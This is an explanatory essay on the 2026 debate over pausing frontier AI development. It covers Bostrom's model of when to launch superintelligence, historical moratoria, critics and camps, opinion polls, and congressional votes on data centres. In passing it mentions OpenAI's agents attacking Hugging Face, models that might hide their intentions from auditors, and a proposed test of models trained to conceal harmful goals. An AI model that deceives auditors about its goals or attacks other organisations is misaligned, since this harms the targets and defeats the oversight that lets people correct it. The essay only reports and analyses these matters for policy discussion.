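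During a pause, something other than AI could wipe out humanity, such as an engineered pandemic that AI could have helped to stop. If other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and successful AI would remove it, they add about 0.08 percentage points to the reduction in AI risk needed to justify waiting, however many people would live in the future. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised by how easily humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder argues that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading better safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely.

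### Bostrom's model

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Success would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the risk that everyone dies. This holds for any risk below 97 per cent.

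The result is less of a recommendation than it sounds. At a risk of 97 per cent, few people would trade a fairly secure 40 years for a 3 per cent chance of 1,400. The threshold also depends on how many years AI would add. If AI extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

The next model allows a delay, during which people die at a rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 a year. After a successful launch, the rate falls to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. Safety research reduces the initial risk *p*₀ at a rate *r*. If the launch comes after *t* years, a person can expect to live for

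(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

more years. The first term counts the years people live while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or immediately if this is zero or less. The next table gives the best delay for several cases, calculated from the formula.

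| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The risk falls each year by a percentage of its current level, so a 10 per cent fall takes a 20 per cent risk to 18 per cent. Long delays make sense when the risk is high and safety research makes steady, moderate progress. Waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if the research is very fast.

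Bostrom also varies the assumptions. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the best delay grows from 8 months to 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life are worth less to them. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. Delays lengthen somewhat if people are averse to gambling with their lives.

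A less visible assumption, about the death rate, has a larger effect. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, because that is the constant rate that gives an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, since most people are not yet old. Using 0.75 per cent in the formula, without the complications, raises the best delay in the same case from 8 months to more than 11 years. That is too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the right answer is somewhere in between. But the model clearly overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

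### When a pause would help most

Bostrom thinks safety research will speed up once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because researchers can then study that system and use it as an assistant. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a gradual slowdown. In his more detailed model, the best policy is therefore often to pause for months or a few years just before full deployment, and sometimes also to hurry to reach that point, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

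Bostrom's argument depends heavily on that burst of progress, which he assumes without evidence from real systems. He may be right that access to the finished system helps, but GPT-6 Astra was already hard to test, and a more capable model could be harder still. Bostrom also models safety tests and finds that launching when the results look good is better than launching on any fixed date. His simulated tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

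A late pause also depends on stopping in time. *AI pause the case for ASAP* objects that nobody can stop AI development the moment they decide stopping is important, and that the danger would keep growing while they tried.

Bostrom warns advocates of an early pause that people may conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one. A commenter on *AI pause can be the best course of action* warned that the idea of pausing could be ridiculed if GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 all arrived without disaster. GPT-5 and GPT-6 have since arrived, and company leaders now take slowing down more seriously than they did in 2023. But the attack on Hugging Face also happened in that time, so the warning has not been fairly tested.

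### Whose interests count

Bostrom's calculations include only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. On this view, the best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 25-year-old has more time to wait for a safer launch than someone with terminal cancer. Bostrom argues that the poor and miserable also have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch. He considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would justify longer delays. But he thinks this view rests on confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it.

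In 2003 Bostrom had counted future people too, and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his 2026 paper, reaches a very different result but does not withdraw the earlier one. In a note introducing the paper online, Bostrom says he had planned to include an analysis that counted future people, but left it out for length. In the discussion of the paper, he adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is the correct one.

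In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards advanced AI better than his advice to slow down once it arrives. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But it does show that someone who cares mainly about people now alive can consistently accept a risk that someone who cares about all future people would find outrageous.

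### Pauses that ended and pauses that lasted

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that governments or scientists lift some moratoria on technologies quickly, while others become indefinite bans. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society will impose an indefinite pause on advanced AI. By this he meant legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, though not necessarily forever.

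| Restriction | Barnett's category | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Soon lifted | Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in 1975 and resumed work |
| Consumer genetic screening, 2013 | Soon lifted | The US regulator let the company 23andMe bring back health reports in stages from 2015 |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Soon lifted | US funding resumed in late 2017, but the government suspended some of it again in 2025 |
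| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Became a ban | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| Human cloning and inheritable gene editing | Became a ban | Many countries still forbid them |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Became a ban | A three-month halt led to a phase-out, which ended in 2023 |

Some of these cases don't fit his categories well. Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, lost its US funding for about three years, so the return was not quick. The moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed instead of becoming a ban, and the later treaty let the nuclear powers keep developing weapons by testing them underground. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had weakened it only a few months before the Fukushima accident, so the 2011 halt returned the country to an earlier policy.

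The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most hopeful precedent for a temporary pause. The scientists who wanted to do the research asked for the pause themselves and could agree on laboratory precautions within months. AI developers would be just as keen to resume, but they have no comparable precautions to agree on. Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because a model might hide its intentions and nobody can prove that it is safe. Most proposals also don't make clear what evidence would end a pause.

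Bans on human cloning have lasted partly because few people want to clone anyone and many find it wrong in itself. Companies and governments expect enormous gains from AI, so the pressure to lift a ban on it would be much stronger. Germany's phase-out of nuclear power is a closer match, because the industry was valuable and the public feared it. But Germany could replace its reactors with other sources of electricity, while a country without advanced AI might have no substitute.

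Bostrom describes another way a pause could become permanent. Officials could postpone a launch each time the date arrived, because the danger is immediate and the benefits come later, just as a swimmer who dreads cold water may keep deciding to get in a minute later. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one developer or an international body had control. He therefore sees the least risk of permanence when a leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He sees the most risk in a strictly enforced global ban, because no country could carry on and show the others what they were missing.

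Barnett argues that a permanent ban would need something close to a global police state, because cheaper computing and better algorithms would let more and more people break it. He compares the temptation to break it with the one that sustains tax havens, which survive although most governments would like to close them. This is a serious warning about what a ban lasting generations would require. That requirement also makes a permanent ban less likely, since many governments would rather end the pause than build a police state to enforce it.

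Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can matter more than the deaths during a short delay. In the earlier calculation, a year's pause had to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the pause had a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, it would have to cut the risk by about 1.4 points, and with a 5 per cent chance, by nearly 5 points. In this calculation, a permanent ban is almost as bad as extinction for people now alive, because they would live 40 more years instead of 1,400. If AI would add only 20 years to those 40, they would lose a third as many years from a ban as from extinction.

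### Whether development would start again

Some opponents argued in November 2026 that a pause would end the investment that drives AI progress. A temporary stop could then do permanent damage even if no one extended it, because the money and the researchers would have gone elsewhere.

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, replied that month that people would hardly forget a useful technology. She also argued that too little restraint is far worse than too much. Her first point is persuasive about knowledge, but an industry can decline without anyone forgetting how its products work. Few American companies built nuclear reactors after the 1980s, and when construction resumed, it was slow and expensive. AI companies would be better placed because they could keep selling their existing models during the pause.

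Her second point holds for a delay that eventually ends. If a pause lasted ten years too long, about 7 per cent of the people now alive would die in those years at today's death rate. Even if AI would have saved all of them, extinction would be worse because it would kill everyone. But the comparison also depends on how likely each mistake is. If ending the pause ten years earlier would have added only 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction, the longer pause would be worse for people alive today. Counting future generations shifts the balance heavily towards Grace's view.

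In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause that would keep some of the investment going. Chip factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to chips that can only run approved models. The old chips would gradually go out of service. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, one of the researchers, Wesley Holliday, describes a "temporary but durable" stop of perhaps ten years. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the group, says the pause could last more than a decade, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

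Chips built for a single model are unattractive now because companies replace their models so often. A pause would make these chips a better investment, and customers would keep the benefits of existing AI. Fewer training chips would be available when the pause ended, which would reduce the danger of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. But if a government decided after five years that the pause was causing more deaths than it prevented, it would be hard to reverse course, because factories would have to start making training chips again.

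## How critics describe the debate and its camps

The October plan would halt the training of frontier models for perhaps ten years, while people kept using AI and factories kept making AI chips. Neither "pause" nor "race" describes this plan well. Some critics think these two words have confused the debate, and that the names people call each other have made the confusion worse.

### Whether the choice is between pausing and racing

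Critics often complain that talk of a pause draws attention away from what a government could do short of one. It could require audits, tax research compute, delay releases, pay for safety research, or do several of these at once.

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a debate about pausing AI in 2023. Belrose's essay on safety research and Barnett's warning about indefinite bans were both part of it. David Manheim, a policy researcher, wrote an opening essay to establish what participants meant by a pause. In the comments, he complained that opponents were still attacking the six-month halt from that year's open letter, which hardly anyone in the debate was proposing. He wanted a moratorium leading to permanent restrictions on any system that developers could not rigorously show to be safe.

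Barnett answered that he was taking people at their word, since a moratorium normally means that nobody builds the technology until the moratorium ends. Tens of thousands of people had signed the letter, and others were calling for an indefinite pause. He did not object to lasting rules against dangerous AI, if anyone knew how to write them, but he would rather discuss how much companies should spend on safety compared with capabilities. Manheim agreed that this was the main issue, but he still wanted a "stop button" in case the spending failed, and doubted that anyone could build one later.

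Barnett was right about the letter's wording, and Manheim was right that an objection to a six-month halt may not apply to a permanent rule. But until somebody can prove that a system is safe, Manheim's permanent rule is very close to the indefinite ban that Barnett feared.

The false-choice objection works against campaigners who would use a pause and nothing else, but it doesn't show that the power to stop training is unnecessary. A company with auditors and a large safety budget still has to decide whether to start its next training run when the auditors are unsure, and a government still has to decide whether it wants the power to forbid that run.

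### What would end a pause

In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, responds to Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that builds AI by asking, "a pause toward what, exactly?" He treats the report as a call for a pause, although Anthropic had only floated a mechanism for one. The company acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but Hahn objects that it supplied none. He asks what alignment research would have to achieve, how well people would have to understand a model's inner workings, and who would check. He thinks a pause without answers to these questions only postpones the problem.

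Some supporters of slower progress have listed what they would do with the extra time. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, did so in a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He wants much better methods for understanding models, well-funded outside auditors with plenty of practice, and detailed investigations of individual incidents. He would also prepare for biological attacks.

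A regulator would need a way to tell when these tasks were finished. One clear standard would be to train ten models to hide a harmful goal, mix them with ten normal ones, and require outside auditors to identify at least nine of the ten with hidden goals. But auditors who passed this test might still miss a hidden goal in a stronger model.

It is easier to set an end condition for a pause that targets a specific danger. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra once asked Narayanan what he would do if a randomised trial showed that AI could talk ordinary high-school students through making smallpox, including how to get past the checks on DNA orders. She asked whether he would support a pause until people had strengthened those checks and confirmed that the AI could no longer guide students through the process. Narayanan said he would, if freely downloadable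 models were not competitive with the best ones and a pause would really hinder attackers. So even a leading critic of pauses can accept one with a clear trigger and end. Loss of control is harder to treat this way, because nobody can list all the ways it might happen.

Hahn also thinks the debate neglects the people who would have to judge whether the condition had been met. Policymakers and regulators already use AI for research and analysis. If this weakens their judgement, he argues, they will be worse at supervising AI, and "you cannot pause your way to better human judgment". He gives no evidence that this has happened. The danger is plausible, but it is a reason to govern how officials use AI, which a government could do with or without a pause.

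### How safe is safe enough

Engineers who license reactors have to decide how safe is safe enough, and one of them thinks people debating a pause have skipped this step. HeadTopics' *AI開発一時停止への懐疑論*, a Japanese summary dated 25 November 2026, reports her complaint without naming her. She is probably Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. The summary's interviews appear to come from a WIRED feature. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian report on that feature, attributes a very similar objection to Khlaaf, that people often discuss human extinction without quantified evidence.

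In the Japanese summary, the engineer says that judging safety requires an estimate of how many people could die, and that the debate lacks the data to make one. She also finds the popular comparison between AI and nuclear weapons inconsistent, because people who make it tend to dismiss the standard methods of nuclear risk assessment as inadequate for AI, even though engineers learned to manage nuclear danger with those methods.

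*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a similar argument in more detail. A society has to agree how much risk it will accept in return for a technology's benefits before engineers can test systems against that limit. Because no such agreement exists for AI, developers can choose thresholds that nobody can verify and describe their products in the language of safety engineering.

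In its simplest form, this kind of analysis lists the possible accidents and estimates the yearly probability *p* of each and the number of deaths *n* it would cause. The expected number of deaths per year is

*p*₁*n*₁ + *p*₂*n*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*n*ₖ.

If people would accept one death a year from AI for every million people, the limit would be about 8,300 deaths a year worldwide. An accident that killed everyone would reach that limit in expected deaths if its probability were one in a million per year. Several AI researchers put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 per cent or more, which is about 1 per cent a year. If they are right, the risk is some 10,000 times too high. The risk may be acceptable if they are badly wrong, but no test can currently measure a probability that small.

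The demand for numbers doesn't clearly count against a pause. A reactor's owner can't get a licence without showing that the risk is below the limit, and the same rule would stop AI companies from training stronger models. Khlaaf could answer that regulators don't make every manufacturer prove its product won't cause extinction, and that somebody first has to show a credible way for AI to do so. The disagreement would then be about what counts as credible. Khlaaf does worry about AI, and told WIRED that using current models to run nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures.

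### The word "doomer" and the middle ground

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, complained that online debate about AI had become tribal. The two sides insult each other as "doomers" and "accelerationists", the latter meaning people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, many of the people called doomers prefer to call themselves advocates of AI safety. The label makes it easy to dismiss them as a group. After many users found GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". One disappointing product was poor evidence about later models, and within a year OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

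Dario Amodei uses the word "doomerism" too, although he shares many of the fears it refers to. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) told readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more generally, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He says some of the least sensible people received the most attention in 2023 and 2024. They sounded like preachers or science-fiction writers and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says this provoked a backlash, so by 2026 politicians were thinking more about AI's opportunities, although the danger was closer.

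Amodei wanted governments to start with limited rules. He wrote that much stronger action might become necessary, but only with better evidence of a concrete and imminent danger. By September he had seen enough to call for slower progress. In November he still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". A critic has to answer these two claims separately, because a halt could be the best outcome even if no one could arrange it.

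Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Amodei's January essay on his blog, thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He called "doomerism" a slur and said that Amodei had not dealt with the arguments of people more worried than he is. He wrote that any plain account of very powerful AI will sound like science fiction, and that Amodei had opened his own essay with a scene from a film about aliens. He also accused Amodei of "asymmetric bothsidesism", meaning that Amodei presents himself as the sensible person between two extremes when one of them is much closer to the truth.

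They also disagree about what caused the backlash. Mowshowitz blames a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, and the fact that nobody had died yet. Neither he nor Amodei offers much evidence. Mowshowitz accepts part of Amodei's account, since he considers the 2023 pause letter a mistake and says some bills set their compute thresholds too low. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is less worried about public opinion than either. She says some people see the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god", but she doesn't think involving it is very dangerous.

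Leahy and Gabe had made a harsher complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. Anthropic had just adopted a responsible scaling policy, which lets a company continue building stronger models as long as its safeguards keep pace. According to the post, Amodei used the policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The research group ARC called its own version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe said AI companies then used this description against anyone who wanted development to stop. They accused many safety researchers of lying by publicly supporting policies that let companies continue while privately wanting a stop.

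One commenter replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15. That is fair if the person admits to preferring $20. Another wondered whether the researchers wanted a stop at all. A proposal isn't right just because it falls between two others. This criticism applies more to the way Amodei describes his opponents than to his whole case, because he does give reasons against a halt, chiefly the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states will lead.

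### Slowing down without stopping

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* although he does not want a pause. In comments that thezvi quotes, Ball said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

This makes sense only if progress is about to become extremely fast. Samuel Hammond, an economist who supports pacing, expects that once AI can do all of AI research, an improvement that now takes three to six months could arrive every day. If a rule then required a month between such improvements, progress would be about 30 times slower than it could be but still three to six times faster than it is now. If the acceleration never came, the rule would have no effect, because companies would already be taking longer than a month. Ball's position therefore depends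 less on Hammond's speculative forecast than one might expect.

Ball thinks that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". Moderate prudence, as he sees it, would still take whole organisations and a great many capable people. He thinks that a modest effort by today's civilisation involves more brainpower than all of humanity had until recently. He disagrees both with people who expect AI to change little, and so see no need to prepare, and with people who expect the change to overwhelm humanity whatever it does. He argues that humanity has come through many transformations and that the United States is well placed to lead it through this one. He ends by asking who the real optimist is and who the real doomer is.

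Mowshowitz answers that Ball takes human-level AI seriously but doesn't expect superintelligence in the form that others fear, and that if Ball is wrong, moderate prudence will probably not be enough. Mowshowitz supports such prudence anyway, because its downsides are small and it would help in every case. The two differ in their forecasts about superintelligence, and no current evidence can settle who is right.

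Others support pacing for reasons that have little to do with extinction. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post from August, warns that a lot of technical change in a very short time will strain already fragile institutions. Its author wants to slow AI development so that society has a chance to adapt, and doubts that companies under pressure to justify their valuations will slow down on their own.

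In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) presents pacing as a way to go faster, summing up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The line adapts a saying from military training, where a soldier who rushes to reload fumbles and loses time. OpenAI's recent experience fits the saying fairly well. Rodriguez describes how the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after it discovered how good its Astra model was at hacking. Better security from the start might have avoided the interruption. A real disaster could set the industry back years, as Fukushima did to nuclear power.

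This is a good argument to use on people who want AI as soon as possible, but it justifies slowing down only to the extent that the lost time is made up later. Someone who wants to delay superintelligence by ten years to prevent extinction needs another argument.

### Stopping now

Some people think pacing is much too weak. Leahy and Gabe want all progress towards human-level AI to stop, and think there is a more than 10 per cent chance that everyone dies if it doesn't. Manheim proposes permanent restrictions, which would also go well beyond a pause with an end date.

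Irving, who puts the risk at about 50 per cent, thinks a company should stop without waiting for the rest. He rejects the idea that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In remarks quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, he says the danger is now too great for it to be rational for anyone to work on capabilities at a leading lab, and that one company's stopping would make it easier for others to follow. He adds that this conclusion depends on the level of danger. If the risk were small, a company that stopped alone would give up its position for little benefit. In August, Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but he was much less sure of his own view than he had been two weeks earlier.

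Estimates of the risk don't predict these positions very well. Thomas sees about a 40 per cent chance of an outcome roughly as bad as extinction and another 30 per cent chance of a future far worse than it could have been, though he calls these numbers very approximate. Yet he endorsed a letter that asks only for the ability to slow down later, because he thought it was close to the best that so many people could agree on. Leahy and Gabe object to such compromises when people use them to hide what they believe. Thomas published his fears along with his support for the letter, so their charge of dishonesty doesn't apply to him.

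### Critics who reject both camps

In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, several writers rejected both such warnings and the usual ways of dismissing them.

Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the public hears only two opinions: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are marketing. It says nobody can calculate the chance of extinction, and that a percentage only makes a guess look like mathematics. But it considers the fear sincere, because warnings that lead to hearings and pauses are terrible marketing for companies about to sell shares. Krieger's *AI* gives this some support, reporting that shares in chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD fell after Amodei's September essay because investors wondered whether slower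 development would reduce spending on chips.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, is by two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe. "P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. They see little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition, but they point out that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own, especially when governments or criminals use it. They want people to examine the actual steps that would lead to a catastrophe. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the remedies are less sweeping than either side expects.

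Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* rejects an assumption it finds among both enthusiasts and doomers, that AI has awesome power. The essay argues that this assumption suits an industry that has long set the terms of the debate. It cites Emily Bender, a critic of the 2023 letter, who complains that journalists accept whatever industry insiders say and either ignore the critics or label them sceptics.

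These writers disagree too much to make good allies. Prospect argues that the industry has created a myth about how powerful its products are, while Breakthrough Journal argues that the products are powerful enough to be dangerous. Prospect distrusts the insiders, whereas Big Technology considers them sincere. The suspicions about the companies' motives also conflict. One is that companies exaggerate the danger to sell more AI, which would mean they want to grow faster. Breakthrough Journal also mentions the theory that they want to escape a ruinously expensive race, which would mean they want to slow down.

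Bender's complaint is a good reason to interview more people from outside the industry, but a weaker reason to reject what insiders say, because a self-serving account can still be accurate. Khlaaf's objection is more useful here because she says what evidence is missing.

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, by researchers at the Institute for Progress, separates the question of whether automated AI research would be dangerous from the question of whether slowing it down is a good response. Mowshowitz thinks sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how much progress people expect, which mostly concerns the danger. But Leicht argues against a pause even when addressing people who fear a catastrophe, so whether to slow down has to be answered separately. The table sorts the main positions by both questions.

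| Is the risk of catastrophe serious? | Should AI development stop? | Who takes this position |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yudkowsky, PauseAI, Irving, Leahy and Gabe |
| Yes | No, but it should slow down | Amodei, Ball, Thomas |
| Yes, at least for the sake of argument | No, because a pause would make things worse | Leicht |
| Less than many fear | No, because safety research needs stronger models | Belrose |
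| Extinction is unproven, but other dangers are real | No, deal with each danger separately | Khlaaf, Narayanan and Kapoor, Breakthrough Journal |
| Not the main concern | Stop building data centres | AI Now Institute, many local campaigners |

The labels explain little, as the last row shows. Khlaaf doubts the numbers behind the fear of extinction, so "doomer" doesn't suit her. "Accelerationist" would be absurd, because she works at the AI Now Institute, which wants a national moratorium on data centres.

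People in different camps can also agree on a lot. In the WIRED feature, as reported by Mediafax, Sayash Kapoor says that AI may give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years because defences take time to adapt. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also wants society to have time to prepare its defences. He would slow the development of the most advanced systems, while Kapoor would rather strengthen the defences directly.

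## How voters, lawmakers and companies have treated pauses

Most Americans would agree with Bengio about the speed of AI development. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled US adults in late September 2026 and found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

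Far fewer people want development to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov had surveyed a week earlier wanted a complete stop, partly because respondents hoped for medical discoveries. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Amodei's proposals combine the same two aims.

### What people want a slowdown to do

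Support for a pause depends a good deal on the options pollsters offer. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned two YouGov polls in 2023, which Vox covered in *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* and *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. The Future of Life Institute ran a poll in autumn 2025, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports another from December 2025.

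| Poll | Who answered | What the poll asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, summer 2023 | 1,001 people | Slowing AI development down or speeding it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 people | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether to build superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
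| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast |

Fox News found the largest majority, but for the least demanding position, since someone who wants more testing and no delay could choose "careful". The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow superhuman AI, so it doesn't show how many would lift the ban once safety was proven. That figure is also compatible with CBS News' finding, since a person can want to keep today's AI and forbid a superhuman one. None of these questions describes PauseAI's proposal, which would leave existing models in use but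 stop companies from training better ones.

The figures also don't show that support has fallen since 2023, because the earlier poll asked what should happen to the speed of AI, while AP-NORC asked what people thought of that speed. Fox News could compare answers over time and found that concern had grown. In December 2025, 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years before.

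When AP-NORC asked adults what the government should prioritize, keeping AI under human control and protecting workers ranked highest, with about 8 in 10 calling each extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. In the CBS News survey, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

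A pause on training would do more about loss of control than about misuse or job losses. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters' reporters that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down I-35 day and night. Those trucks would probably rely on specialised software, which a limit on frontier models might not cover. A driver like him could therefore lose his job even if he supported a slowdown and it took effect.

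Politicians also have little to gain from the issue so far. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans hold that view. But only 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. The industry led narrowly, although 82 per cent of voters in the first AI Policy Institute poll didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. The Fox News poll's five options split the people who wanted some kind of government control, which probably explains part of the difference.

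AI researchers have been more divided than the public. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The survey was taken before AI models did much AI research and before any had attacked another company.

### What Congress voted on

The votes in Congress have been about electricity costs. In September 2026 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. It would have required state regulators to consider making data centres pay for the power lines and plants they need. On 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 to take up the bill, three votes short of the 60 needed. In CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, calls the bill "totally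 optional" because regulators could consider such a rule and then reject it.

The election also affected the vote. The bill's sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was in a close race, and his opponent's advertisements called him the "face of data centers". According to the Associated Press's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026), Democrats knew that passing the bill could help Husted.

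On 9 November, after the midterm elections, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader bill that would make data-centre developers pay their own energy costs. The vote was procedural and only opened debate on the bill (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). The bill's larger purpose is to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. If it works, companies may find it easier to get power for new data centres.

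Neither bill would limit how many data centres companies build, although the Associated Press reports that about 6 in 10 Americans support such a limit, including most people in both parties. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop construction altogether. Like every other bill, it will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by the end of the current term on 3 January 2027. Pointer wrote in October that none of the proposed measures to regulate AI was likely to advance soon.

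States and towns have done more than Congress, but New York's order and the local pauses apply to buildings. They show that officials can temporarily stop local construction, but they are much weaker evidence of whether any government would stop a company from training a model.

Trump has dismissed calls for more regulation or a slowdown, and 67 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI. But his administration has accepted parts of the plan in Amodei's September essay. On 29 September major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, and he also welcomed a new hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. Both measures could help people find out about a dangerous model. But the accord can't force a company to slow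 down, and breaking it carries no legal penalty.

Legislators may become more willing to act. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. It is less clear what the companies will ask for. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was promoting a draft bill in Congress in October that was much weaker than Amodei's November proposals. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on assessing risks and reporting incidents.

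Six weeks later, Amodei wrote in his essay that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its mind, since one of its policy staff had promised to revise the wording on state laws within days of the leak. Tech Trenches suspects that the private draft is a better guide to what the company wants. The next draft should help settle this, because so far the essay's speed limit has no bill text or sponsor.

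### The company pauses of 2026

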